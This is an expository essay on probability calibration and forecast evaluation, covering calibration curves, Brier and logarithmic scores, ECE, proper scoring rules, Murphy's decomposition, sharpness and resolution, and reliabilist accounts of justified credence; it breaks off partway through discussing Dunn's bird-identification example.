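# Is calibration enough to make probabilities reliable?

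## What calibration and the standard measures say

Calibration is a match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather service is calibrated if rain falls on about 70 percent of the days for which it announced a 70 percent chance of rain, on about 20 percent of the days for which it announced 20 percent, and likewise for every other figure it uses. Anyone or anything that issues probabilities can be calibrated or miscalibrated, including a doctor estimating the chance that a patient has a disease, an analyst forecasting an election, or a machine-learning model that attaches a confidence to each of its answers.

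People who use such numbers want to know whether they deserve to be believed and acted on, which we can call probabilistic reliability. Calibration seems to be a large part of this, perhaps all of it, because events given a calibrated probability of 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Researchers usually report calibration alongside a few other measures, each of which detects some faults in a forecast and misses others.

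### Calibration and the calibration curve

A finished list of forecasts pairs each forecast with its outcome, recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The list is calibrated if, for every probability p that appears in it, the event happened in a fraction p of the cases where the forecaster said p. Real lists are almost never exactly calibrated. If a forecaster says 0.7 for each of ten independent events, and each has a 70 percent chance of happening, exactly seven will happen only about 27 percent of the time.

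Statisticians therefore define calibration for the population from which the list comes. Write X for the forecast and Y for the outcome. The forecasts are calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=p) = p$$

for every p in use. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, give the example of a diagnostic system that tells some patients they have a 70 percent chance of a disease. Calibration requires that about 70 percent of those patients have it. The requirement applies to the group as a whole and puts no constraint on any single patient. A finite record is then evidence about the population, better or worse according to its length.

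Analysts usually check calibration by drawing a calibration curve, in a plot called a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows the stated probability and the vertical axis the observed frequency. If the forecaster uses only a few round figures, the analyst counts how often the event happened for each figure and plots a point. Most statistical models produce a different number for nearly every case, so the analyst first sorts the forecasts into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots each bin's event frequency against its average forecast. Calibrated forecasts give points on or near the diagonal. Points below it mean the probabilities were too high, and points above it mean they were too low.

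Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 day-ahead rain forecasts for Niamey, in Niger, from the European weather centre's ensemble of 52 parallel simulations. Rain fell on 12.5 percent of days when the forecast probability was between about 0.17 and 0.38, and on 48 percent when it was between about 0.40 and 0.81. The calibration curve therefore lies below the diagonal throughout the first range and most of the second, which means the forecast probabilities there were too high. With only 86 cases, some of that could be luck, and the plot includes a band showing how far a perfectly calibrated forecast would stray by chance. Analysts usually add a histogram, since the curve alone does not show how many forecasts each point is based on.

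### Five measures on one small record

The other measures are easiest to follow on a single invented record. Over twenty days a forecaster uses two figures, 0.2 and 0.8.

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The lower figure is exactly right. The higher one is too high, since rain fell on only 60 percent of those days.

**Accuracy** is the fraction of correct yes-or-no predictions. To compute it from probabilities, one normally counts anything above one half as a "yes":

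$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{correct yes} + \text{correct no}}{\text{all cases}}$$

Accuracy here is (6 + 8)/20 = 0.70. It depends heavily on how common the event is. The website of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a standard introduction to these methods, gives the example of a made-up year of rain forecasts. The forecasts were correct on 82 rainy days and 222 dry days out of 365, an accuracy of 0.83. But 260 of the days were dry, so forecasting "no rain" every day would have scored 0.71.

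**AUC**, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, measures ranking ability. The curve shows how the share of events caught and the share of false alarms both grow as one lowers the cut-off for saying "yes". The area beneath it has a simpler meaning. Pick one case where the event happened and one where it did not; AUC is the chance that the first had the higher forecast, with ties counting half:

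$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i:\,y_i=1}\;\sum_{j:\,y_j=0}\left[\mathbf{1}(x_i>x_j)+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}(x_i=x_j)\right]$$

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of events and non-events. The record has 8 rainy days and 12 dry ones, hence 96 pairs. In 48 of them the rainy day had the higher forecast, and 40 are ties, so AUC is (48 + 20)/96, or about 0.71. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means none.

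This formula uses only the order of the forecasts. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) includes a proof that any strictly increasing transformation of the forecasts leaves AUC unchanged. Halving every probability in the record would therefore keep the AUC at 0.71 but make the forecasts badly wrong as probabilities.

**The Brier score** is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome:

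$$\text{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_i (x_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. On 14 days the forecast missed the outcome by 0.2 and on 6 days by 0.8, which gives (14 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64)/20 = 0.22. Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His original version adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the score used today.

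**The logarithmic score**, or log loss, looks at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened and takes its negative logarithm:

$$\text{Log} = -\frac1n\sum_i \left[\,y_i\ln x_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-x_i)\right]$$

The record comes to (14 × 0.223 + 6 × 1.609)/20, or about 0.64, and again lower is better. The main practical difference from the Brier score is the penalty for extreme mistakes. Someone who gives probability zero to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty, and their average stays infinite no matter how many good forecasts they make.

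The Brier score and the logarithmic score can rank the same forecasters differently. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared several agencies' day-ahead forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency's forecasts had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's, 0.184 against 0.193, but an infinite logarithmic score against Dublin's 0.587. Which agency forecast better depends on how serious an error one considers being certain and wrong. The economist Reinhard Selten, whom the paper quotes, thought it unacceptable to treat such an error as unforgivable.

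**Expected calibration error (ECE)** condenses the calibration curve into one number. Sort the forecasts into bins, take the gap in each between the average forecast and the event frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar y_b-\bar x_b\right|$$

In the record, half the cases have a gap of 0 and half have a gap of 0.2, so ECE, the average gap, is 0.10. Some authors, including Chatterjee and Barber, square the gaps before averaging, which would give 0.02. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same version, and estimates of ECE also depend on the choice of bins.

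Machine learning often uses a variant that compares a classifier's confidence in the label it picks with how often that label is correct, as in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). Under this variant, a 0.2 chance of rain becomes a prediction of "dry" with confidence 0.8. All twenty days in the record then fall into one bin, with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 0.7, and the error happens to be 0.10 again.

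Now suppose the forecaster had said 0.6 on the days when the forecast was 0.8, with everything else the same.

| Measure | Saying 0.2 and 0.8 | Saying 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0 |

The change makes the record perfectly calibrated but does not affect accuracy or AUC. The Brier and logarithmic scores improve only somewhat, because they also depend on things other than calibration.

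### Proper scores

Brier's reason for proposing a new score was that the existing ones tempted forecasters to cheat. A forecaster who knew the scoring system could do better by "hedging", that is, by announcing something other than what they thought would happen. A proper score removes the temptation: forecasters expect their best result by stating the probability they actually believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if the honest statement is the only one with the best expected result. (They treat scores as rewards, so that higher is better. Most of the recent literature, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), treats them as penalties.)

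For the Brier score the proof takes a line. If you believe the chance of rain is p and you announce q, your expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

You cannot affect the first term on the right. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so you get the best expected score only by reporting the probability you believe. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too.

The absolute error, |q − y|, looks like an equally sensible choice, and it fails. The expected penalty is now

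$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q = p+q(1-2p)$$

which is a straight line in q. If p is above one half the line slopes downward, and the best announcement is q = 1. Someone who believes in a 70 percent chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 0.7 and only 0.30 for claiming certainty. (Under the Brier score the same two announcements cost 0.21 and 0.30.) The twenty-day record shows the damage. Its average absolute error is 0.38, and replacing the overstated 0.8 with the correct 0.6 raises it to 0.40. Absolute error punishes the forecaster for becoming calibrated.

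Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) point out in *Properization* that accuracy is a proper score, contrary to some claims on blogs, but not a strictly proper one. If you believe the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives the best expected accuracy, but so does reporting 0.51 or 0.99, because accuracy depends only on which side of one half the report falls. Accuracy therefore gives you no incentive to report the exact probability.

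### When the metrics look good

When a developer or forecasting service reports good results on the standard metrics, they usually mean that ECE and the Brier score are low, and accuracy and AUC are high, on test data that played no part in building the model. None of these metrics has a universal cut-off, so the natural comparison is with the score that a forecaster with no special information would get on the same cases. The solar-flare forecasts from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration do well on these measures. Their calibration curve stays close to the diagonal, and they rank the days best of the four sources. Their Brier score is 0.144, compared with 0.211 for forecasting the overall flare frequency every day, and their accuracy is about 80 percent, compared with 70 percent for the same constant forecast.

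A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that a 110-layer image classifier was more accurate than a much older 5-layer one but far worse calibrated, with confidence well above its success rate. This pattern does not always hold. *VOLTA* (2026), reviewing later work, cites a 2021 comparison in which newer designs were both accurate and well calibrated. But because the measures can disagree, people give little weight to a single good score and ask for several.

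In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three terms, and meteorologists call the first, which measures miscalibration, "reliability". The 2020 paper by Dimitriadis and colleagues uses "reliable" and "calibrated" as synonyms from its first sentence. This usage makes calibrated probabilities reliable by definition, but it doesn't show that they deserve to be believed or acted on. Calling Murphy's term the miscalibration term helps keep the two ideas apart.

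Whether calibration is enough then depends on what one wants it for, and at least three different things are in play.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can know less than a poorly calibrated one. The community website LessWrong gives the example of two people choosing between two options. Person A is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time, while Person B is 99 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time. Only A is perfectly calibrated, but B plainly knows more and has a better Brier score (about 0.10, compared with 0.24 for A, where lower is better). It is therefore unclear how much even a long calibrated record shows about a forecaster's knowledge.

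Forecasts can also be judged by how much they help people make good decisions. Brier warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies is "not sufficient to indicate how useful the forecasts are". Murphy later distinguished a forecast's quality, which is how well it agrees with what happened, from its value, which is how much it helps someone make a decision. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. A forecast's value also depends on who is using it and the consequences of their mistakes.

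The remaining version belongs to epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a belief is justified when the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs. A belief held to degree 0.7 is neither true nor false in the ordinary way, so they need another way to judge processes that form degrees of belief, and calibration is the obvious candidate. The question is whether calibration of the process is enough for a degree of belief to count as reliably formed. Someone could answer yes and still think that Person A knows very little.

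## Calibration, sharpness and resolution

The easiest way to become calibrated is to find out how often an event happens and give that figure every time. If it rains on 20 percent of days, a forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated without using any information about that day's weather. Meteorologists call this forecast "climatology", and we can call the person who issues it a base-rate forecaster.

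Suppose three people forecast rain for the same 100 days, 20 of which turn out wet. We also assume that the frequencies match those a very long record would show, so that luck doesn't affect the comparison.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Wet days | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% on all 100 days | 20 | 0.16 |
| B | 60% on 20 days, 10% on 80 days | 12 and 8 | 0.12 |
| C | 100% on 20 days, 0% on 80 days | 16 and 4 | 0.08 |

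A is the base-rate forecaster. A and B are both exactly calibrated. C has the best Brier score of the three but is not exactly calibrated. No rain fell on a fifth of the days for which C was certain of rain, and rain fell on 4 of the 80 days for which C ruled it out.

The invented scores are realistic in size. For rain forecasts in Chicago, the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld gives a Brier score of about 0.16 for the constant forecast and about 0.13 for professional forecasters. The professionals' advantage was about 0.03, a little less than B's.

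### Murphy's decomposition

Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the Brier score into three terms, which explain how C can win. Deriving them takes two steps of school algebra.

Suppose a forecaster says x_k on n_k of the n days, and it rains on a fraction ȳ_k of those days. On the wet ones the squared error is (1 − x_k)², and on the dry ones it is x_k². The average over these days is

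$$\bar y_k(1-x_k)^2+(1-\bar y_k)x_k^2=(x_k-\bar y_k)^2+\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)$$

This is the identity that proved the Brier score proper, with an observed frequency in the place of a belief. Averaging over all the figures the forecaster uses gives

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(x_k-\bar y_k)^2+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)$$

The left-hand sum is the miscalibration term. The right-hand sum is the average variance of the outcomes among days with the same forecast. It is small if those days were nearly all wet or nearly all dry.

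The second step compares that variance with the variance of the outcomes over the whole period, which is ȳ(1 − ȳ), where ȳ is the base rate. Sorting days into groups lowers the average variance within the groups by exactly the variance between them:

$$\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)=\bar y(1-\bar y)-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2$$

(To check this, multiply out both sides. Each comes to ȳ minus the average of ȳ_k².) Substituting it into the previous equation gives Murphy's result:

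$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(x_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The uncertainty term depends only on how common the event is, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days. Here it is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
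|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

On this score, C loses 0.01 by overstating but gains 0.09 by separating wet days from dry ones much better than B does.

*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert) gives a shorter way to calculate the same three numbers. It uses the Brier scores of the original forecasts, the same forecasts after recalibration, and a constant forecast of the base rate. For C, recalibration means saying 80 percent instead of 100 and 5 percent instead of 0, and the three scores are 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. Miscalibration is how much recalibration lowers the score (0.08 − 0.07), and resolution is how much lower the recalibrated forecasts score than the base-rate forecast (0.16 − 0.07).

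The uncertainty term also explains why Brier scores from different sets of events are hard to compare. A, who knows only the base rate, scored only slightly worse than the US agency's solar-flare forecasts, at 0.144, but started with less uncertainty. Rain falls on 20 percent of the days A forecasts, while flares happened on about 30 percent of the days in the agency's comparison.

The terms are harder to estimate from real records. If a model gives a different number for every day, each group contains one day and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty, as if the forecaster had sorted the days perfectly. Analysts avoid this by grouping similar forecasts into bins, but Siegert points out that Murphy's terms then add up to the score obtained by replacing each forecast with its bin's average, which generally differs from the score of the original forecasts. Even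 when no binning is needed, *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* reports that a decomposition computed from a finite record gives too optimistic an estimate of the score that recalibration could achieve.

### Sharpness, resolution and refinement

Sharpness and resolution are easy to confuse, because people use both words for forecasts that commit themselves. Sharpness is how far the stated probabilities are concentrated near 0 and 1, and you can compute it before a single outcome is known. For a fixed average forecast, one convenient measure is the variance of the forecasts:

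$$\text{Var}(x)=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(x_k-\bar x)^2$$

Resolution uses the same formula with observed frequencies in place of stated ones, so calculating it requires the outcomes. If a forecaster is calibrated, every x_k equals ȳ_k, the average forecast equals the base rate, and the two formulas give the same value. B's forecasts have a variance of 0.2 × 0.4² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.04, which is also B's resolution. A's variance and resolution are both 0.

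C's forecasts have a variance of 0.16 but a resolution of only 0.09, so part of their sharpness doesn't help separate rainy days from dry ones. Forecasts can be just as sharp without separating them at all. Someone who picks 20 days at random and forecasts a 100 percent chance of rain on those and 0 percent on the rest is exactly as sharp as C, but it will rain on a fifth of the days in each group. Resolution is then 0, miscalibration is 0.16 and the Brier score is 0.32, twice as bad as A's.

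Resolution can mislead in the opposite direction because it doesn't depend on which probability the forecaster assigned to each group. A forecaster who gives a 0 percent chance of rain before every wet day and a 100 percent chance before every dry day has the highest possible resolution and the worst possible Brier score.

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) describe forecasting as two tasks, sorting days into bins and labelling each bin with a probability. Miscalibration measures the errors in the labels, and their "refinement score" measures the quality of the sorting. The refinement score is the average variance within the bins, which is the right-hand sum after the first step above. It equals uncertainty minus resolution, so lower is better. In one of their examples, it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. A forecaster who says 75 percent on odd days and 25 percent on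 even days sorts the days perfectly, so the refinement score is 0, but mislabels both bins, so the miscalibration is 1/16. A forecaster who says 50 percent every day has a miscalibration of 0 but puts all the days in one bin, which does nothing to separate rainy days from dry ones.

Miscalibration is much easier to correct than poor resolution. In their guidance, the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state that statistical correction can in principle always remove miscalibration but cannot improve resolution. Anyone with C's record can correct C's forecasts by replacing 100 percent with 80 and 0 with 5. A's record, however, contains no information that would help anyone tell wet days from dry ones.

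Forecasts can also be corrected day by day, before the record is complete. Foster and Hart replace each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast. They prove that in the long run this lowers the Brier score by at least the miscalibration term, whatever the weather. They conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

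C's forecasts are more informative than B's, but readers need to correct them before taking them literally. C said that rain was impossible on 80 days, and it rained on four of them, so a reader who took the zeros literally would be badly misled. A reader who takes B's 10 percent literally will be right about how often it rains on such days.

### Other proper scores

The decomposition also works for scores that don't square the errors. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, prove that any strictly proper score for yes-or-no events splits into one part that measures calibration and another that measures how informative the forecasts are. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extends the three-term version to events with any finite number of outcomes, such as rain, hail, snow or sunshine.

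The general form needs two quantities. Let e(p) be the penalty you should expect if the right probability is p and you announce p. Let d(x, p) be the extra penalty you should expect for announcing x instead. For a strictly proper score d is zero when x = p and positive otherwise. Then

$$\text{average score}=e(\bar y)-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,d(\bar y,\bar y_k)+\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,d(x_k,\bar y_k)$$

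and the terms are again uncertainty, resolution and miscalibration. For the Brier score e(p) is p(1 − p) and d is the squared difference, which gives back Murphy's formula. For the logarithmic score e is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, and d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The logarithmic score changes the order of the three forecasters. A scores 0.50 and B 0.39, while C, like the Korean flare forecasts, scores infinity. If C had said 99 and 1 percent instead of 100 and 0, it would have scored about 0.38, just ahead of B. More generally, Bröcker concludes that we cannot predict how a proper score will rank miscalibrated forecasters, because one forecaster's miscalibration may outweigh another's lack of resolution. After recalibration, both scores rank C ahead of B. C's corrected forecasts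 of 80 and 5 percent have a Brier score of 0.07 and a logarithmic score of 0.26.

### Ranking calibrated forecasters

That agreement has an explanation. DeGroot and Fienberg found a way to say that one calibrated forecaster is better than another without first choosing a score, by asking whether one could imitate the other. If I can reproduce your forecasts using only mine and some dice, you know nothing useful that I don't.

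Formally, let ν₁(x) be the share of days on which the first forecaster says x, and ν₂(y) the share on which the second says y. A randomising recipe h(y | x) gives the chance of announcing y when the first forecaster has said x. The first forecaster is at least as refined as the second if some recipe satisfies, for every y,

$$\sum_x h(y\mid x)\,\nu_1(x)=\nu_2(y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_x h(y\mid x)\,x\,\nu_1(x)=y\,\nu_2(y)$$

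The equation on the left ensures that the imitation uses each figure as often as the second forecaster does, and the equation on the right ensures that it is calibrated. For calibrated forecasters, such an imitation is possible exactly when the first forecaster is "sufficient" for the second, a term statisticians use following David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments.

C can imitate B by randomising. When C's corrected forecast is 80 percent, C announces 60 percent with probability 11/15 and 10 percent otherwise. When it is 5 percent, C announces 60 percent with probability 1/15 and 10 percent otherwise. On average, this produces 20 announcements of 60 percent, 12 of them followed by rain, which matches B's record. B cannot imitate C this way, because randomising mixes days that the original forecaster had separated. The frequency of rain in each new group therefore lies between the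 original's lowest and highest frequencies, and no mixture of B's 10 and 60 percent days can have rain on 80 percent of them.

The base-rate forecaster, A, comes last in this ordering, since anyone can imitate A by ignoring their own forecast. The forecaster who says only 0 or 100 percent and is always right comes first. DeGroot and Fienberg show that if one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another, the first also does better on every strictly proper score. Bröcker adds that if one forecaster is sufficient for another, the first has at least as much resolution, whether or not either is calibrated.

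Many pairs of forecasters, however, cannot be ranked. A fourth forecaster, D, says 0 percent on 50 days, all of which stay dry, and 40 percent on the other 50, of which 20 are wet, so D is calibrated. B cannot imitate D, because B has no group of days on which it rains less than 10 percent of the time, and D cannot imitate B, because D has no group on which it rains more than 40 percent of the time. Each has information that the other lacks, since D can name 50 days that are certain to be dry and B can name 20 that are more likely than not to be wet.

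A numerical test from DeGroot and Fienberg confirms this. For any cut-off t, the test takes the amount by which each forecast falls short of t, counting zero if it doesn't, and averages it over the days. The more refined forecaster must have at least as large an average at every cut-off. At t = 0.05 the averages are 0.025 for D and 0 for B. At t = 0.4 they are 0.20 for D and 0.24 for B. Neither is more refined, because D has the larger average at the first cut-off and B has the larger average at the second.

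A single score will still put any two forecasters in order or declare a tie, but different scores give different answers:

| Measure | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Logarithmic score (lower is better) | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated and have a total resolution of 0.04 on Murphy's measure, so neither property can be used to decide which forecaster is more useful. That depends on whether you need to be sure of a dry day or warned of a likely wet one.

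### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

If neither calibration nor sharpness is enough alone, an obvious remedy is to require calibration, which excludes the bluffer, and then prefer the sharpest forecasts that pass, which counts against the base-rate forecaster. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, made this the general principle that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration.

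They focused mainly on forecasts of quantities such as wind speed or inflation, where the forecaster gives a whole distribution of possible values. Analysts commonly check such forecasts by noting the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome fell. For an ideal forecaster, these percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 100.

Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds in which the state of the atmosphere varied and four forecasters announced distributions. The ideal forecaster gave the true distribution for the current state, the base-rate forecaster always gave the long-run distribution, and the other two saw the current state but distorted it. For all four, the outcomes were spread almost perfectly evenly across the percentiles of the announced distributions. The ideal forecaster's 90 percent intervals contained the outcome 90.0 percent of the time, and the base-rate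 forecaster's 90.7 percent. But the base-rate forecaster's intervals were wider, at 4.65 units compared with 3.29 for the ideal forecaster.

The principle rests on the idea that no forecast can be better than the true distribution given everything there is to know. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured, in deliberately loose terms, that looking for the sharpest calibrated forecasts is equivalent to looking for that ideal. They also showed that the conjecture fails if "calibrated" means only that outcomes fall evenly across the forecast percentiles. In their counterexample, the true distribution is wide on one occasion and narrow on another. The forecaster announces a distribution that is too narrow on the first occasion and too wide on the second, so that the errors cancel in the percentiles. With suitable numbers, the announced variances add up to 0.78 and the true ones to 1.06, so the forecaster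 passes the percentile check with forecasts that are sharper overall than the true distributions.

The loophole closes if outcomes must match forecasts separately for each forecast issued, as in the usual definition of calibration. Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, gives a proof of a few lines, and for yes-or-no events it is especially simple. On days when a calibrated forecaster says x, it rains with frequency x, and the average squared error is x(1 − x). The whole score is therefore

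$$\text{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_i x_i(1-x_i)=\bar y(1-\bar y)-\text{Var}(x)$$

For calibrated forecasters, being sharper is the same as having a better Brier score. Because the Brier score is proper, no forecaster can expect to score better than one who states the correct probability given all the available information. Therefore, no calibrated forecaster with the same information can be sharper than that one.

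The principle works less well as a rule for choosing between actual forecasters. Applied literally to A, B and C, it rules out C for a miscalibration of 0.01 and picks B, whose Brier score is 50% higher than C's. It can't rank B and D until someone specifies a measure of sharpness. Tsyplakov, who defends the conjecture, concedes to its critics, the economists James Mitchell and Kenneth Wallis, that the criterion seems somewhat excessive in practice, because exact calibration may be unattainable and a proper score already balances calibration against sharpness. The principle works better if one recalibrates every forecaster before comparing sharpness, which would put C ahead of B, but this requires enough past forecasts to estimate the corrections.

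### Poor forecasters and unpredictable events

The third term, which Murphy described as uncertainty "inherent in the events", does not measure how predictable the events were. It is the base rate multiplied by its complement, so it is the same for a sequence of coin tosses as for a perfectly regular alternation of heads and tails. A forecaster with low resolution therefore cannot use it to show that nobody could have done better.

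A forecaster who says 50 percent every time about an event that happens half the time is calibrated, has zero resolution and gets a Brier score of about 0.25, whether or not the event follows a pattern. Foster and Hart note that if the event is like a fair coin toss, independent each time, no one can get below 0.25 in the long run, so the forecaster is as good as anyone could be. In their other example, rain falls every second day, and someone who had spotted the pattern would score 0.

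Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, give an intermediate example. Half of all cases have a visible feature. The event happens in 90 percent of the cases with the feature and 10 percent of those without it. A forecaster who used the feature would have a Brier score of 0.09, while one who always forecast 50 percent would score 0.25. The avoidable difference of 0.16 is an example of grouping loss.

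The defence is therefore right that low resolution alone does not show that a forecaster is poor, because the forecasts and the overall frequency are identical in all three cases. One also needs to know what was predictable, and the forum post *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* points out that there is no baseline for this, since nobody knows the true probabilities. It suggests comparing forecasters' scores with the scores they should expect given their stated probabilities. This doesn't help here, because every calibrated forecaster gets exactly the score they expect. A forecaster who says x expects a Brier score of x(1 − x), and the equation above shows that a calibrated forecaster gets that score. A, for example, expects 0.16 and gets 0.16. The comparison detects miscalibration, but even the laziest calibrated forecaster would pass it perfectly.

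Comparing people who forecast the same events is more informative. B's resolution of 0.04 proves that some of the variation in those 100 days was predictable, so unpredictable weather cannot explain why A's resolution was lower. This does not prove that A is incompetent, because B may have had a radar image that A never saw. If every available forecaster had zero resolution, however, the events might be unpredictable, or the forecasters might all be missing the same thing. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that the loss usually described as irreducible is irreducible only relative to a given set of information. The 0.09 in their example could shrink if someone found a second relevant feature.

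The opposite mistake is to credit a forecaster with resolution that took no skill. In a place with wet winters and dry summers, a forecaster can beat the constant forecast just by knowing the season. Siegert therefore recommends measuring resolution against the best forecast that is easily available, and shows how much this can matter using a model's predictions of average European summer temperature from 1983 to 2009, scored in degrees with a measure for forecasts of quantities. The model's resolution was 0.079 degrees against the long-run distribution of temperatures, but only 0.043 against a simple formula that predicts each summer from the one before, so nearly half of the apparent resolution came from a warming trend and the similarity of one summer to the next.

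Whether a forecaster is to blame for low resolution is a different question from whether to rely on the forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues take the position of a user who has to choose between competing forecasters and cares about their absolute performance, not about differences in the information they had. If rain were unpredictable beyond its base rate, A's 20 percent would be the best probability anyone could have. In this example rain is more predictable than that, so although A's 20 percent is correct about the 100 days taken together, anyone who has heard B's forecast for tomorrow has reason to believe a different probability.

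## The case for defining reliable belief by calibration

Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, is the view that justified beliefs come from processes that tend to produce true beliefs. Looking at a nearby object in good light is such a process, but wishful thinking is not. Reliabilists measure a process's reliability by the share of the beliefs it produces that are true.

Degrees of belief, which philosophers call credences, don't fit this measure, because they are neither true nor false. One could instead count a success whenever someone has a credence in a proposition that turns out to be true. Tang (2016), in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence*, gives a case where this goes wrong. You know that it rains on 90 percent of days in your city, but every day for a month you have a credence of only 0.51 in rain. If it happens to rain every day that month, all the propositions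 are true and your process counts as perfectly reliable, although your credence should have been much higher.

A better measure would account for the size of the credence. It could measure how close credences come to the truth, as the Brier score does, or how well they match frequencies, as calibration does. Both measures rank processes that produce full beliefs in the same order. If we treat a full belief as a credence of 1, and a fraction r of a process's beliefs are true, its Brier score is 1 − r and its miscalibration term is (1 − r)², so a process with a higher share of true beliefs does better on both. The two measures can disagree about credences in general, and Dunn (2015), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, argues that reliability is calibration.

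### Dunn's argument against closeness to the truth

Dunn first considers the strongest version of the rival view, which measures closeness to the truth with the Brier score, a proper score, rather than absolute error.

The main premise is that a process that produces middling credences can be as reliable as one that produces high credences. Dunn supports it with a comparison from full belief. Suppose one process produces beliefs like "it will be cloudy today or over 70 degrees", and another produces beliefs like "it will be cloudy today". The first process's beliefs are less informative about clouds, but they can be right just as often. Similarly, a credence of 0.6 is less informative than a credence of 0.9, but that alone should not make the process that produces it less reliable.

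The Brier score conflicts with this premise. Consider a process that always issues a credence of 0.6 and another that always issues 0.9. Each outperforms every other constant credence when the share of true propositions equals the credence it issues. In those conditions the scores are

$$0.6\times0.4=0.24\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.9\times0.1=0.09$$

and lower is better. If all the propositions are true, the scores are 0.16 and 0.01, so the process that issues 0.6 still comes out behind. Dunn argues that no other proper score would help, since any measure of closeness to the truth must favour higher credences in true propositions. With the logarithmic score, for example, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.67 and 0.33.

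A further premise is that the more reliable a process is, the more justified the credence it produces. If reliability were closeness to the truth, a credence of 0.6 could then never be highly justified. Dunn tests this on three ways of identifying birds. The first responds to a blue patch in a tree with a credence of 0.95 that there is a blue jay, and 95 percent of the time there is. The second responds to a red patch with a credence of 0.7 that there is a cardinal. Berries are red too, so there is a cardinal only 70 percent of the time. The third is a distorted version of the first and responds to the same blue patches with a credence of only 0.6.

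| Process | Credence | Share true | Brier score | Miscalibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue jays | 0.95 | 95% | 0.0475 | 0 |
| Cardinals | 0.7 | 70% | 0.21 | 0 |
| Blue jays, distorted | 0.6 | 95% | 0.17 | 0.1225 |

The distorted process has a better Brier score than the cardinal process. A reliabilist who used the Brier score would therefore have to say that the distorted process produces better justified credences, which Dunn considers absurd. Someone who sees a red patch can do no better than a credence of 0.7, while someone who sees a blue patch and adopts a credence of 0.6 has misjudged what blue patches indicate.

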